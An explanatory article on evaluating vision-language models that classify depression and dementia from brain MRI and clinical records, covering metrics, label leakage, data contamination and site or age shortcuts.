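# Evaluating vision-language models for brain-scan classification before clinical use

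## How a vision-language model classifies a patient from a brain scan

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Several research groups now propose using such models for binary classification, which here means sorting patients into one of two diagnostic groups, such as depressed or not depressed, or cognitively normal or in decline. The model uses a brain scan and a clinical record together. The scan is usually a structural MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scan, which shows the brain's anatomy, including the folds of the cortex, the size of the fluid-filled ventricles, and any tumour. Measuring brain activity requires a different kind of scan.

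Unlike a conventional image classifier, a vision-language model receives text along with the image, and for many patients the text alone is enough to guess the diagnosis. Most of the difficulty in evaluating these systems comes from this extra information.

### From the patient to the prompt

The pipeline that Vu and Balloccu built for *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) shows the usual steps. For a hypothetical 41-year-old woman in FOR2107, a German research cohort on affective disorders, the record starts as a row in a spreadsheet. It holds her age, years of schooling, body mass index, and answers to questionnaires on stress, resilience, social support, drinking and life events such as a separation or a lost job. Software turns each cell into a sentence, because language models handle sentences better than column codes. For example, a number under a social-support item becomes a statement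 that she often feels like an outsider.

Her scan is a block of about 12 million voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. The pipeline reduces it in two ways. First, a plotting program draws three slices through the brain, seen from the side, the front and above, and adds coordinates and left-right labels. These slices contain a little over 1% of the voxels. Second, the pipeline uses a standard atlas to divide the brain into named regions, a process called parcellation, and writes out the volume of each region as text. The atlas Vu and Balloccu use has 48 regions of the cortex. It groups the hippocampus with the deeper structures, so the text leaves out the hippocampus's volume, even though its shrinkage is the best-known scan sign of Alzheimer's disease.

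Other groups put the measurements into words differently. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AD-Reasoning*, a system for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, compare each volume with the norm for the patient's age and convert the difference into an adjective. A hippocampus between 1 and 1.5 standard deviations from the norm counts as "mild" atrophy, and one between 2 and 3 as "significant". A volume of 4,724 cubic millimetres, which is 27.3% (2.19 standard deviations) below the reference mean, therefore enters the prompt as significant atrophy. Cheng, Ray and Yang (2025), in *Data-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, combine six such volumes into a synthetic radiology report. *Tabular LLMs for Interpretable Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Prediction with Multimodal Biomedical Data* (2026) uses no image and gives the language model the regional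 measurements as a table or as sentences, so any error by the measuring software enters the prompt as fact.

Everything then goes into one prompt. In Vu and Balloccu's version it announces clinical information and MRI data, names the two permitted labels and asks for two fields, a category and a short explanation. The researchers fix the opening characters of the answer, so that the next token (a word or piece of a word) is where the label begins: "Major", for major depressive disorder, or "Control". The whole diagnosis comes down to the balance between two probabilities:

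P(depression) = p("Major") / [p("Major") + p("Control")]

The explanation comes after the label, so it cannot have influenced the choice. Chen and colleagues' system writes its reasoning before the diagnosis, so the reasoning can influence the diagnosis. However, *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which presents a model for CT scans, warns against assuming that a generated rationale reveals the computation behind an answer.

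Some classifiers choose a diagnosis without generating text. Cheng and colleagues' model converts the scan and a short phrase naming each diagnosis into lists of numbers, then picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the scan's. On 268 scans from 79 people, it was 78.8% accurate at separating Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and normal ageing.

### How the image reaches the language model

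Inside a language model every token is a long list of numbers, and an image has to take the same form before the model can use it. Two components do the conversion. An image encoder, a network trained on pictures, turns the image into a set of visual features. A connector then translates those features into lists of the length that the language model uses for words. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) sets this out as a chain of functions. With x for the image, g for the encoder, c for the connector and t for the text, the model computes

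p(next token | c(g(x)), t)

The connector may be a small network that converts features one for one, or a resampler that compresses any number of them into a fixed-size set.

According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the encoder in Google's MedGemma 1.5 handles only flat images, so software cuts an MRI volume into horizontal slices. If there are more than 85 slices, the software keeps 85 evenly spaced ones. Each slice becomes 256 visual tokens, so 85 slices produce 21,760 tokens. That is about two thirds of the 32,000 tokens that the developers allowed for scan and text together in training.

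Other designs take in the whole volume. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 200 publications and found drawbacks to every approach. Processing slices separately weakens the continuity between adjacent levels of the brain, while compressing a full volume can obscure a small lesion. The language model cannot recover anything the encoder drops, because it has no other access to the scan.

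After the connector, visual tokens and word tokens stand in one sequence, and nothing in the design obliges the model to give the visual ones any weight. In Brain3D, a brain-MRI model that Ye and colleagues describe, training sets a single number that scales how strongly the visual tokens count. Most models have no such explicit dial, but training settles the matter for them too. It rewards correct prediction of the next token and is indifferent to where the prediction came from. If the words already predict the answer, the model gains little by learning to use the picture, and the formula above collapses to

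p(label | image, text) ≈ p(label | text)

*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) calls this over-reliance on linguistic knowledge a "language prior". *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) gives the example of a set of chest X-ray questions in which a certain phrasing nearly always goes with the answer "yes". A model can learn to answer from the phrasing without using the X-ray.

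The effect is large in other branches of medicine. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 46.9% of questions about tissue images correctly with no image supplied, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53.5% correctly, both far above chance. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a model that accepts only text scored 55.3% on 2,548 chest X-ray cases. Part of this is because multiple-choice options give hints that a patient's record does not. But *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports the same reliance on text when models receive both text and an image. When the image was swapped and the text kept, one MedGemma model's accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.72. Conflicting text lowered every tested model's accuracy to between 0.17 and 0.34.

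Relying on the patient's record can be reasonable, since psychiatrists diagnose depression largely from what patients tell them. It becomes a problem when a developer credits the scan with accuracy that came from the questionnaire, or when a clinician treats the model's output as evidence independent of the record.

### General, medical and neuroimaging models

General models, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen family, learn from a broad mixture of text and pictures. Five of Vu and Balloccu's twelve models were Qwen models. Medically tuned models start from a general model and continue training on clinical material, which for MedGemma 1.5 included 167,674 MRI studies of the head, abdomen and knee. Neuroimaging-specific models concentrate on the brain. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, Neuro-VL, which was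 trained on nearly a million studies from one health system. The wider family of brain-imaging models includes many that produce no language. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) analysed 86 models from this wider family.

Medical tuning helps somewhat with images. MedGemma 1.5 has only 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), yet it classified conditions on MRI with 64.7% accuracy, against 55.5% for the far larger Gemini 3 Pro. The test scans came from the same network of outpatient centres as MedGemma's training scans, which probably raised its score. On written medical exam questions, Gemini scored 95.1% and MedGemma 69.1%. Google's developers say MedGemma is not meant for deployment without clinical fine-tuning.

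A medical label on a model also doesn't predict how well it will do on a given disorder. Vu and Balloccu ran two earlier MedGemma models on patient records alone. The smaller model had F1 scores (explained below; 1 is perfect) of 0.13 on depression and 0.74 on cognitive decline, while the larger scored 0.47 and 0.07. The larger model was better on depression but worse on cognitive decline, so size wasn't a reliable guide either.

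Evaluators can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as MedGemma, Qwen or Neuro-VL, run it on a hospital's own machines and inspect its internal values. A closed model such as GPT-5.4 runs on the company's servers, where outside evaluators cannot inspect its internal values and the company can change or withdraw a version. Using a closed model can also limit which patients a test includes. The agreements covering FOR2107 forbid passing the data to third parties, which makes it hard to send her record and scan to an outside company's model.

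### Counting right and wrong labels

Binary classification has four possible outcomes, and every score in this field is calculated from their counts. The table gives these counts for two general models in Vu and Balloccu's study. They are calculated from the published scores and the group sizes (701 people with active major depression and 1,071 controls). Both models received the clinical record but no scan.

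| Model | Depressed, labelled depressed | Depressed, labelled control | Control, labelled depressed | Control, labelled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 564 | 137 | 97 | 974 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58 | 643 | 0 | 1,071 |

Precision is the share of positive calls that are right. The larger model labelled 661 people depressed and was right about 564, a precision of 85%. Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of true cases found: 564 of 701, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom the model correctly leaves alone, here 974 of 1,071, or 91%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

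F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and comes to 0.83. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so a model cannot buy a good F1 with precision alone. The smaller model has perfect precision and perfect specificity, and misses 92% of the depressed patients. Its F1 is 0.15. Its accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is still 64%, which sounds tolerable until one notices that labelling everybody a control would give 60%.

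F1 also has a weakness, because it is calculated without the last column of the table. A program that labelled all 1,772 people as depressed would have a specificity of zero but an F1 of 0.57, far higher than the smaller model's.

Given the scan alone, Chen and colleagues' system was 71.2% accurate at separating cognitively impaired people from normal ones. Its recall was 95.3%, but its specificity was only 12.3%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test group was impaired, so labelling everyone impaired would have been about as accurate. Accuracy was 88.8% with clinical text alone and 93.3% with both text and scan, so the scan appears to add 4.5 percentage points. But the combined version's reported recall of 88.7% and specificity of 95.0% give 93.3% accuracy only if about 26% of the group was impaired, which is inconsistent with the 71% implied by the scan-only results for the same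 test set. The recall and specificity may have been swapped in the combined version's row. Reporting the counts of true and false positives and negatives would have settled the question.

### Proposed uses and the cost of an error

The proposals come mostly from university groups and differ in how much of the work they would give to software. The most limited use is triage, where software decides which scans a radiologist should look at first and a person still examines every one. Zhao and colleagues would also use it to confirm diagnoses and to help radiologists and treating physicians where subspecialists are scarce. The system in *EMAD* (2026) drafts a structured Alzheimer's report and links each claim to a phrase in the record and a place on the scan. Other proposals would use the model to make the diagnosis. In *MDD-Thinker*, Sha, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose a language model for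 diagnosing major depression because they say current methods often rely on subjective assessment and fail to combine different kinds of clinical information.

The same error does more harm when the model's output has more influence on a patient's care. A case missed in triage waits longer in the queue, whereas a diagnostic label can determine treatment. A person wrongly told that dementia is likely may give up driving or work, have a lumbar puncture, and live with the fear of decline, while a treatable cause of the memory trouble, such as a thyroid disorder or vitamin B12 deficiency, goes unexamined. A person wrongly reassured loses time to start treatment, arrange care and settle legal affairs while still able to.

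Missing a case of depression is usually worse than a false positive, since untreated depression can end in suicide. But a false positive can leave a patient taking a drug for months with side effects and no benefit, or can lead a doctor to give antidepressants alone to someone with bipolar disorder, whose condition they may worsen. Depression in old age and early dementia can also look like each other, so the patients for whom a doctor would most want help from a scan are often those whose records fit both diagnoses.

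For those patients, the basis for the label matters a great deal. Suppose the model returns "Major Depressive Disorder" for the woman of 41, with a sentence about reduced volume in her frontal cortex. The label may be right and still rest entirely on her answers about stress and loneliness, which her doctor already has. It may even rest on the prompt's mention that MRI data exist, which was enough to change the output of some small models in Vu and Balloccu's tests. A correct label counts the same toward accuracy in all these cases, so an evaluation also has to test whether a scan of a different brain, with the same record and prompt, would change the answer when it should.

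## Establishing what the scan can show about the disorder

An evaluation begins with a written statement of the model's intended use: which patients it is for, what kind of scan they will have had, which diagnosis it has to distinguish from which alternative, and what its answer will change. The wording matters because a scan that is decisive for one purpose can be nearly useless for another. Suppose a 41-year-old woman has become slow and withdrawn over a few months. An MRI scan will usually settle the matter if her doctor suspects a tumour pressing on the frontal lobes, but it will help very little if the doctor suspects major depression.

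### Visible lesions and small average differences

A tumour or a haemorrhage is a change in the tissue that a radiologist can point to on an individual patient's scan. This is one reason doctors scan people with suspected dementia. *Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease in Brazil* describes using CT or MRI at the first assessment to rule out tumours, subdural haematomas (blood collecting between the brain and the skull) and normal pressure hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid that surgeons can often relieve).

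Psychiatrists define depression by symptoms, such as low mood and loss of interest that persist for weeks, and it has no characteristic lesion that a scan could show. Differences in the brain emerge only when researchers average over hundreds of people. In *Quantifying Deviations of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* (2022), Winter, Leenings and colleagues compared patients with healthy controls from the FOR2107 cohort, one imaging measure at a time. Single measures classified only about 56% of people correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers called the differences "remarkably small" and concluded that they could not be used to predict an individual's diagnosis.

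### A search over four million models

A model might still classify people well by combining many small differences. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,801 people from the same cohort, 856 with current or past depression and 945 without.

The starting point was unpromising. On any single measure, as Winter and colleagues note in the study's 2023 preprint, the curves for patients and controls overlap by more than 85%. For two groups of equal size, the best accuracy that any rule can extract from one measure is

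best accuracy = 1 − overlap / 2

so an overlap of 85% caps accuracy at 57.5%, however clever the model. Only a combination of measures could do better.

The researchers therefore gave their models several kinds of data to combine: structural MRI, functional MRI (which tracks brain activity), diffusion MRI (which follows the movement of water along white matter) and a genetic risk score. They paired six families of classifier with different ways of selecting and compressing the measurements, and trained and tested about four million models. With that many models, some will score well by chance, so the researchers chose each model's settings on one part of the data and scored it on a tenth not used in that choice, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test.

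Mean balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%. Guessing would score 50% on this measure regardless of group sizes. Combining the different kinds of scan did not improve accuracy, and neither did restricting the patients to the 599 with acute symptoms, for whom the best result was 61.7%. Results for structural MRI were similar in a second cohort of 1,198 people.

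Even 62% is a high benchmark for a vision-language model, because it came from functional MRI recorded while people lay at rest. Vu and Balloccu's models received structural MRI, which scored lower than every resting-state measure.

Questionnaires outperformed the best brain-based model by almost nine points. A single score for social support reached 70.6%, and one for childhood maltreatment reached 70.5%. Vu and Balloccu list environmental risk factors among the inputs behind the 62% maximum, but in the preprint the questionnaires were a separate comparison. Since the FOR2107 record includes answers about social support, a model that reads the record has a large advantage over one that has only the scan.

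Higher figures for psychiatric imaging are easy to find. *AI-driven early diagnosis of specific mental disorders* lists studies that distinguished bipolar disorder from depression with 75% and 93% accuracy, the first using 26 patients per group. Winter and colleagues attribute many such results to small test sets and to information leaking from the training data into the test. They also report that about a quarter of published prediction models in psychiatry have not been validated.

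Reported accuracy tends to be lower in larger samples. *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders* covered 3,020 people from 13 cohorts and reported accuracies from 45% to 81% at individual sites. Pooling the data from all sites gave 65.2%. When the researchers tested each site with a model trained only on the others, accuracy fell to 58.7%, which suggests that part of the pooled result depended on site-specific differences. An evaluator relying only on the 81% result would have set the benchmark far too high.

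### What structural MRI shows in cognitive decline

Structural MRI is much more informative about Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the hippocampus early. According to the Brazilian guidance, an experienced examiner who inspects the hippocampus by eye can distinguish people with Alzheimer's from cognitively normal people with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 to 85%.

That comparison leaves out the people whose diagnosis is in doubt. *Innovations in Alzheimer's disease diagnostic technologies* describes a classifier that used the texture of the hippocampus. Its AUC was 0.912 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.724 for mild cognitive impairment, the stage at which memory has declined but daily life is largely unchanged. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person.

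Memory clinics often have the even harder task of predicting which people with mild impairment will develop dementia. Vu and Balloccu cite a 2020 systematic review when they decline to treat MRI as a stand-alone test. In the review's 22 studies of hippocampal volume, with 2,209 participants, the measure had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 71%. Of 100 people like those in the studies, about 30 would develop Alzheimer's dementia. The scan would flag 22 of them and miss 8. It would also flag 20 of the 70 who would not develop it, so about half of the people flagged would be false positives. Measuring the wider medial temporal lobe was less accurate, with a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 65%.

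Newer evidence has not improved on this. *Efectividad de la resonancia magnética cerebral en el diagnóstico precoz* (2024), a review of 23 articles, put the sensitivity of the hippocampus at 62% (confidence interval 48% to 79%). It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because of how the original studies selected their patients.

The figures in these reviews are not directly comparable with results on OASIS-3, the research cohort on ageing and dementia that Vu and Balloccu used. Their models had to separate people who were already in decline from people who were not, which is easier than forecasting decline. However, the models did not receive the volume of the hippocampus, the measurement behind the reviews' main figures. The intended-use statement has to specify both the task and the inputs, because a result of 85% could be ordinary or remarkable for a task described only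 as "detecting Alzheimer's disease from MRI".

### How reliable the labels are

All of these accuracies measure agreement with a label that somebody assigned. In FOR2107 the label came from a structured clinical interview, which is more dependable than the self-report questionnaires that many large studies rely on, but psychiatric diagnosis is still noisy. Winter and colleagues took 0.28 from earlier research as a lower bound on the reliability of a depression diagnosis, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the people at a clinic had depression, 0.28 would mean that two clinicians agreed about 64 patients in 100, compared with about 50 by chance.

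Some of the diagnostic errors run in one direction. Raffaelli, Colombo and colleagues (2023) state in *Predicting unipolar and bipolar depression using inflammatory markers, neuroimaging and neuropsychological data* that doctors first diagnose about 60% of bipolar cases as major depression. A model trained on such records will reproduce the mistake, and the test will count it as correct.

Noisy labels drag down the score of a good test, so brain scans might be more informative than 62% suggests. Winter and colleagues estimated how much more with a standard correction, which divides the correlation between predicted and recorded diagnoses by the square root of the reliability:

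corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

For the best single type of scan, an accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. Dividing by √0.28, or 0.53, to correct for a reliability of 0.28 gives a correlation of roughly 0.43, or an accuracy of 71.8%. The researchers describe the effect of better reliability as minor. A gain of ten percentage points is a fair amount, but it is a best case because structured interviews are probably more reliable than 0.28. The correction would also raise the questionnaires' scores.

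By the same formula, if the reliability of the labels were 0.28, even a perfect measure of the underlying illness would correlate with them at only 0.53, which is about 76% balanced accuracy. If a model scores well above that, either the labels are more reliable than assumed or the model's inputs share the labels' errors. Shared errors are likely when the same patient answered both the questionnaire and the interview questions in the same state of mind.

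### When the inputs helped to make the label

In dementia research, a model's input can fully determine the label it is meant to predict. *White matter hyperintensities in cholinergic pathways are associated with dementia severity* sorted participants by the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), a scale of how well a person copes mentally and in daily life. A score of 0 meant normal, 0.5 meant mild cognitive impairment, and 1 or 2 meant probable Alzheimer's disease. A program given the CDR score could reproduce every diagnosis without a scan. Other tests supply part of the definition. *An Increased Aspartate to Alanine Aminotransferase Ratio* required a score below 26 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short test of memory and thinking, for a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment.

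In *MEMOIR-VLM*, Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) describe a diagnostic system built at the University of Southern California. It takes a structural MRI scan, a diffusion scan if there is one, four cognitive test scores including the MoCA, and a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's risk. They trained it on 1,889 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a North American research cohort, and tested it on 474 others. It distinguished people with dementia from cognitively normal people with a balanced accuracy of 91.3%. An image encoder and a small prediction network produce the diagnosis, and the language model never receives the scan, despite the system's name.

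The researchers then ran the trained system with some of its inputs switched off and trained a two-layer network on the clinical inputs alone.

| Inputs | Normal or dementia | Normal, mild impairment or dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical inputs only | 89.3% | 66.6% |
| Clinical inputs and structural MRI | 90.6% | 68.3% |
| Clinical inputs and diffusion MRI | 91.0% | 70.1% |
| Clinical inputs and both scans | 91.3% | 68.2% |
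| Clinical inputs only, simple network | 92.4% | 70.5% |

On the two-way task, adding both scans to the clinical inputs, which were almost entirely cognitive scores, raised performance by 2.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to +5.8), so the true gain may be zero. The simple network, which received no scans, scored 92.4%, and the test did not detect a difference between its performance and the full system's.

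The scan could help more in the three-way task, because cognitive scores separate mild impairment less cleanly. Diffusion MRI added 3.4 points in that task, with an interval from +0.9 to +6.0. This was the only one of the ten comparisons the researchers ran across the two tasks whose interval excluded zero, though they had singled it out in advance. The gain is weak evidence that the scan improves diagnosis, because the simple network did just as well without it. The diffusion scan may have made up for information that the larger system failed to extract from the test scores.

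The scans were still informative. Without the clinical inputs, the system separated cognitively normal people from people with dementia with about 84% balanced accuracy. But the scan mostly repeats what the cognitive tests already show. The tests also have an advantage that no scan can match, because the diagnosis in this cohort is based partly on cognitive assessment, as Gidwani and colleagues acknowledge.

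An earlier version of the system had a more direct leak because its inputs included a detailed form of the CDR score. Gidwani listed "no label leakage" as a design decision on his *MEMOIR-VLM* project page for that version, because the diagnosis itself was not among the inputs. The published paper corrects this. Without the CDR score, balanced accuracy on the two-way task fell from 93.3% to 91.3% for the full system, and from 93.8% to 89.3% for the clinical inputs alone. To prevent leakage, someone therefore has to remove the diagnosis column and also check how each remaining column relates to the way the diagnosis was made.

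The part of the system that uses a language model also had a leak. It retrieves descriptions of similar past patients and prompts the model, Mistral 7B, to make a diagnosis based on them, but the descriptions included those patients' diagnoses. Mistral classified 94.7% of 150 test cases correctly when it could see these diagnoses and 47.3% when the researchers hid them. With the diagnoses hidden, it classified only one of the 150 people as normal, although 50 were.

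The cleanest remedy is a label from an independent source. For Alzheimer's disease, Gidwani and colleagues propose blood markers or PET scans, which can reveal the abnormal proteins amyloid and tau in the living brain. In *A Comparative Analysis of Structural Brain MRI*, Appel, Potter and colleagues (2009) describe the traditional gold standard as identifying the plaques and tangles in brain tissue, which is usually done after death.

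Depression has no equivalent, so evaluators can only adjust the inputs. Vu and Balloccu, advised by researchers in clinical psychology, removed variables that revealed the diagnosis, such as suicidal thoughts. Their best model still reached 86.8% accuracy from the record alone. Stress and loneliness are not diagnostic criteria for depression, but depression affects how a person answers questions about them, so the answers contain much of the same information as the interview.

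### Using the imaging literature as a benchmark

When a model scores far above the realistic figure from imaging studies of the same task, the evaluator should look for another source of its success before crediting the scan.

The rule applies strongly to FOR2107, where an accuracy of 86.8% corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 86%, 24 points above the best result of the four-million-model search. The model had only the record, so the accuracy clearly came from there. If a developer had also supplied the scan and published only the combined score, the result would have looked like a breakthrough in psychiatric imaging.

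Vu and Balloccu tested people with active depression, while Winter and colleagues' main analysis also included people who had recovered, which could have made the scans look less informative than they are. But Winter and colleagues obtained 61.7% for acute patients, so including recovered people is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies' results.

The rule helps little in telling dementia from normal ageing. A score of 85% is plausible from a scan alone, so a combined score of 90% would not look suspicious, and MEMOIR-VLM's 91.3% would have passed. For this task, the evaluator has to compare the full system with a simple model that uses only the clinical data, as Gidwani and colleagues did.

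The rule can also underrate a model that detects something new. Winter and colleagues tested conventional machine learning on measurements extracted from the scans, but did not test deep learning. They cite evidence that linear models perform about as well as deep learning on brain scans in samples of up to about 10,000 people, but they recommend training on much larger collections, where more complex patterns might become detectable. Neuro-VL's training set is well beyond that size.

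The scan can also contribute little because the model is poor at extracting information from it. MEMOIR-VLM identified a person's sex correctly only 55.5% of the time, although other models typically exceed 90% from structural MRI. Gidwani and colleagues take this as a sign that their image encoders are under-trained, and they leave open whether better ones would improve the diagnosis. The result also suggests an easy check for any evaluation, which is to have the model determine sex or estimate age from the scan alone. If it fails, its other results are weak evidence about what the scan contains.

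A developer who believes a model has found a signal that earlier methods missed can test this directly. With the scan as its only input, the model should outperform those methods on the same people, and it should still outperform them at hospitals that contributed no training data.

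## Assembling test cases that cannot be solved without the scan

A model given only the scan cannot use the questionnaires, but it can still reach the right label through shortcuts. It may have trained on other images of the same patients, or it may recognise the hospital from the image. Putting the clinical record back into the prompt adds more shortcuts. Evaluators have to look for them when choosing the cases, because they cannot be detected from the final score.

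### Slices of one patient in both training and test data

Many image classifiers work on one slice of the brain at a time. If a developer randomly splits all patients' slices into training and test data, nearly every patient in the test data will also have slices in the training data. Because neighbouring slices of one brain look very similar, the model can learn to recognise each person's head and the matching label, and then score well without learning anything about the disease.

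Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. They trained the same classifiers on scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy controls from OASIS-1, an earlier release in the same series as OASIS-3, splitting the data in two ways. One classifier labelled 66.0% of the test slices correctly when all of a person's slices stayed on the same side of the split, and 94.2% when the slices were divided at random.

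The researchers then gave each person a random label, so there was no disease pattern to learn. The classifiers scored about 50%, as they should, when the data was split by person, but about 95% when it was split by slice.

Splitting the data by slice instead of by person inflates accuracy most in small studies. With only 34 people, the same classifier scored 99% when the data were split by slice and 54% when split by person.

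Published work contains many such results. Yagis and colleagues matched an earlier paper's 96% accuracy on the same data only when they split the data by slice. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, found only two that met all three of its criteria for credible results. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found a median best accuracy of 97% in analyses with leakage and 86% in those without.

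An evaluator needs to split the data when fine-tuning a vision-language model, adding example patients to the prompt, or retrieving similar cases from a database, but not when running a downloaded general model unchanged. The basic check is to list the identifiers of all patients used in these ways and confirm that none of them appears in the test set, even with a scan from a different visit.

Checking identifiers misses some duplicates, because public collections often contain unlabelled copies. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* audited a popular brain-tumour collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle and found that 79% of the test images had a copy in the training data, usually mirrored or rotated. A search for duplicates therefore has to include mirrored and rotated versions. A useful final check is to retrain the model with random labels, one per patient. If the model still scores well above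 chance, information is leaking somewhere.

### Public cases that the model has already seen

Companies train general models on huge collections of text and images from the internet and rarely publish a full list of what they used, so an evaluator cannot compare patient identifiers to check whether the test cases were in the training data. If the test cases are public, the model may already have seen them with their answers.

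Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, tried four ways of detecting such contamination in open-weight models. One was to search 1.85 million figures from medical papers for near copies of the test images. In SLAKE, a public set of medical images and questions, the search flagged 19.8% of the images with one image encoder and 4.2% with another. The researchers inspected the 20 images flagged under their strict criterion and found that the matches were the same type of picture from different patients, with at most one uncertain case. Brain scans would probably cause many such false alarms, since slices taken at the same level look much alike from person to person.

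Another method relies on the order of the questions in the published file. A model that has never seen the file should find the questions about equally probable in any order. The researchers compared the published order with 10,000 random ones and calculated

p = (1 + number of random orders at least as probable as the published one) / 10,001

A very small p-value suggests that the model trained on the file. All five medical and general models had very small p-values on a public copy of the OmniMedVQA collection, but BLIP-2, an older model without medical training, did not.

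The remaining two methods looked for individual answers that a model predicted unusually easily. They failed because they also flagged BLIP-2, which could not plausibly have seen the material. Xu and colleagues therefore advise against relying on these methods without such a control model.

Using new, unpublished scans is safer than relying on any of these tests, especially if the scans were made after the model's training data were collected. The FOR2107 agreements make it hard to test closed models on that cohort, but they also make it less likely that those models have trained on it.

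### Scanner, site and age differences

If one hospital scanned most of the depressed patients in a study and another scanned most of the controls, a model could do well by recognising the hospital. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* shows that this is feasible. Using 1,880 scans from research on Parkinson's disease, its classifiers identified with 85% accuracy which of 41 sites had produced each scan. Standardising the brightness of the scans did not lower this figure. Classifiers given only a map of how each brain had to be stretched or squeezed to fit a standard template were still 54% accurate.

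Adjusting the images cannot solve the whole problem, because sites also differ in whom they recruit. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) uses "site" to mean the scanner, its settings and the people each centre enrolled. It runs the same tests on an untrained model and on the raw image to find out how much of the site information comes from a model's training. According to its title, site can already be decoded before training, so choosing a different pretrained model is unlikely to remove the problem.

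The Kaggle tumour collection shows how the shortcut can fail on new data. Its training images of glioma, a type of brain tumour, came from one source, and almost all its tumour-free images came from another. Fine-tuned models tended to misclassify gliomas from a different source as another tumour or as no tumour. These gliomas may also have differed medically from the ones used in training.

Age can have the same effect. Suppose the people with dementia in a test set have an average age of 78 and the controls an average age of 66, with a standard deviation of 8 years in both groups. With equal numbers in each group and normally distributed ages, the best rule is to label everyone over 72 as having dementia. Its accuracy is

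Φ((78 − 66) / (2 × 8)) = Φ(0.75) ≈ 77%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the brain shrinks with age, a model could approach this figure by estimating age from the scan, without detecting any sign of dementia.

To measure how well the diagnosis can be predicted without the scan, the evaluator can train a simple classifier on site, scanner, age and sex alone. The vision-language model has to beat this classifier's accuracy. Every site should also contribute people from both diagnostic groups who are similar in age and were scanned on the same machines.

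External validation, or testing at hospitals that supplied no training data, can reveal that a model depends on the original sites, as in the bipolar study described earlier. But it will miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospitals. If dementia patients are older than controls there too, a model that estimates age will still do well. Detecting this shortcut requires an age-matched test group. Because such a group will not reflect the normal mix of patients at a memory clinic, its results should be reported separately.

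### Clues in the record and written findings

Removing the test scores that define a diagnosis still leaves other clues in a patient's record. A prescription for a dementia drug reveals what a doctor has already concluded, and a referral letter can too. A blank field can also be a clue if staff gave a questionnaire only to patients. The simplest protection is to use the record as it stood when the doctor requested the scan.

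Training a language model on the remaining text alone is a better check than reading through it, because a model can combine clues that a person would miss. *MedQA-MM* (2026) did this with two sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. The trained model was given the question and answer options but no image, and it correctly answered 87.8% of the image questions from AMBOSS, a medical study platform, and 56.1% of those from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. A model given only the answer options scored 33% and 34%, so most of the help came from the wording of the questions.

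A prompt can also describe what is on the scan. In *Impact of Multimodal Prompt Elements on Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4(V)*, Schramm, Preis and colleagues (2024) studied this by giving 30 difficult brain MRI cases to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. Two radiology residents chose the slices and wrote a description of the main findings, including their location, shape and brightness. Some prompts also included arrows or the patient's medical history. The model suggested three diagnoses for each case, and the researchers counted its answer as correct if one of them was right.

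| Information in the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Images | 4.4% |
| Images with arrows | 2.2% |
| Images and medical history | 21.1% |
| Written description | 56.7% |
| Images and written description | 60.0% |
| Medical history and written description | 61.1% |
| Images with arrows, medical history and written description | 67.8% |

The description alone was far more useful to the model than the images. Adding the images and arrows to the history and description raised accuracy by 6.7 points, not a statistically significant difference. The residents avoided disease-specific terms in the descriptions, but they knew the correct diagnosis when they wrote them, which may have influenced what they included.

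The version published in *Radiology* in 2025 doubled the number of cases to 60. Accuracy with the full prompt was 69%, according to Health Imaging's *Prompts matter*, and it again fell sharply without the description.

GPT-4V is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models read scans. The experiment's design is still useful because it shows that a test containing radiologists' descriptions partly measures the radiologists' work. A follow-up by the same group, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*, supports this. The language model's diagnostic accuracy rose with the experience of the person who described the scan.

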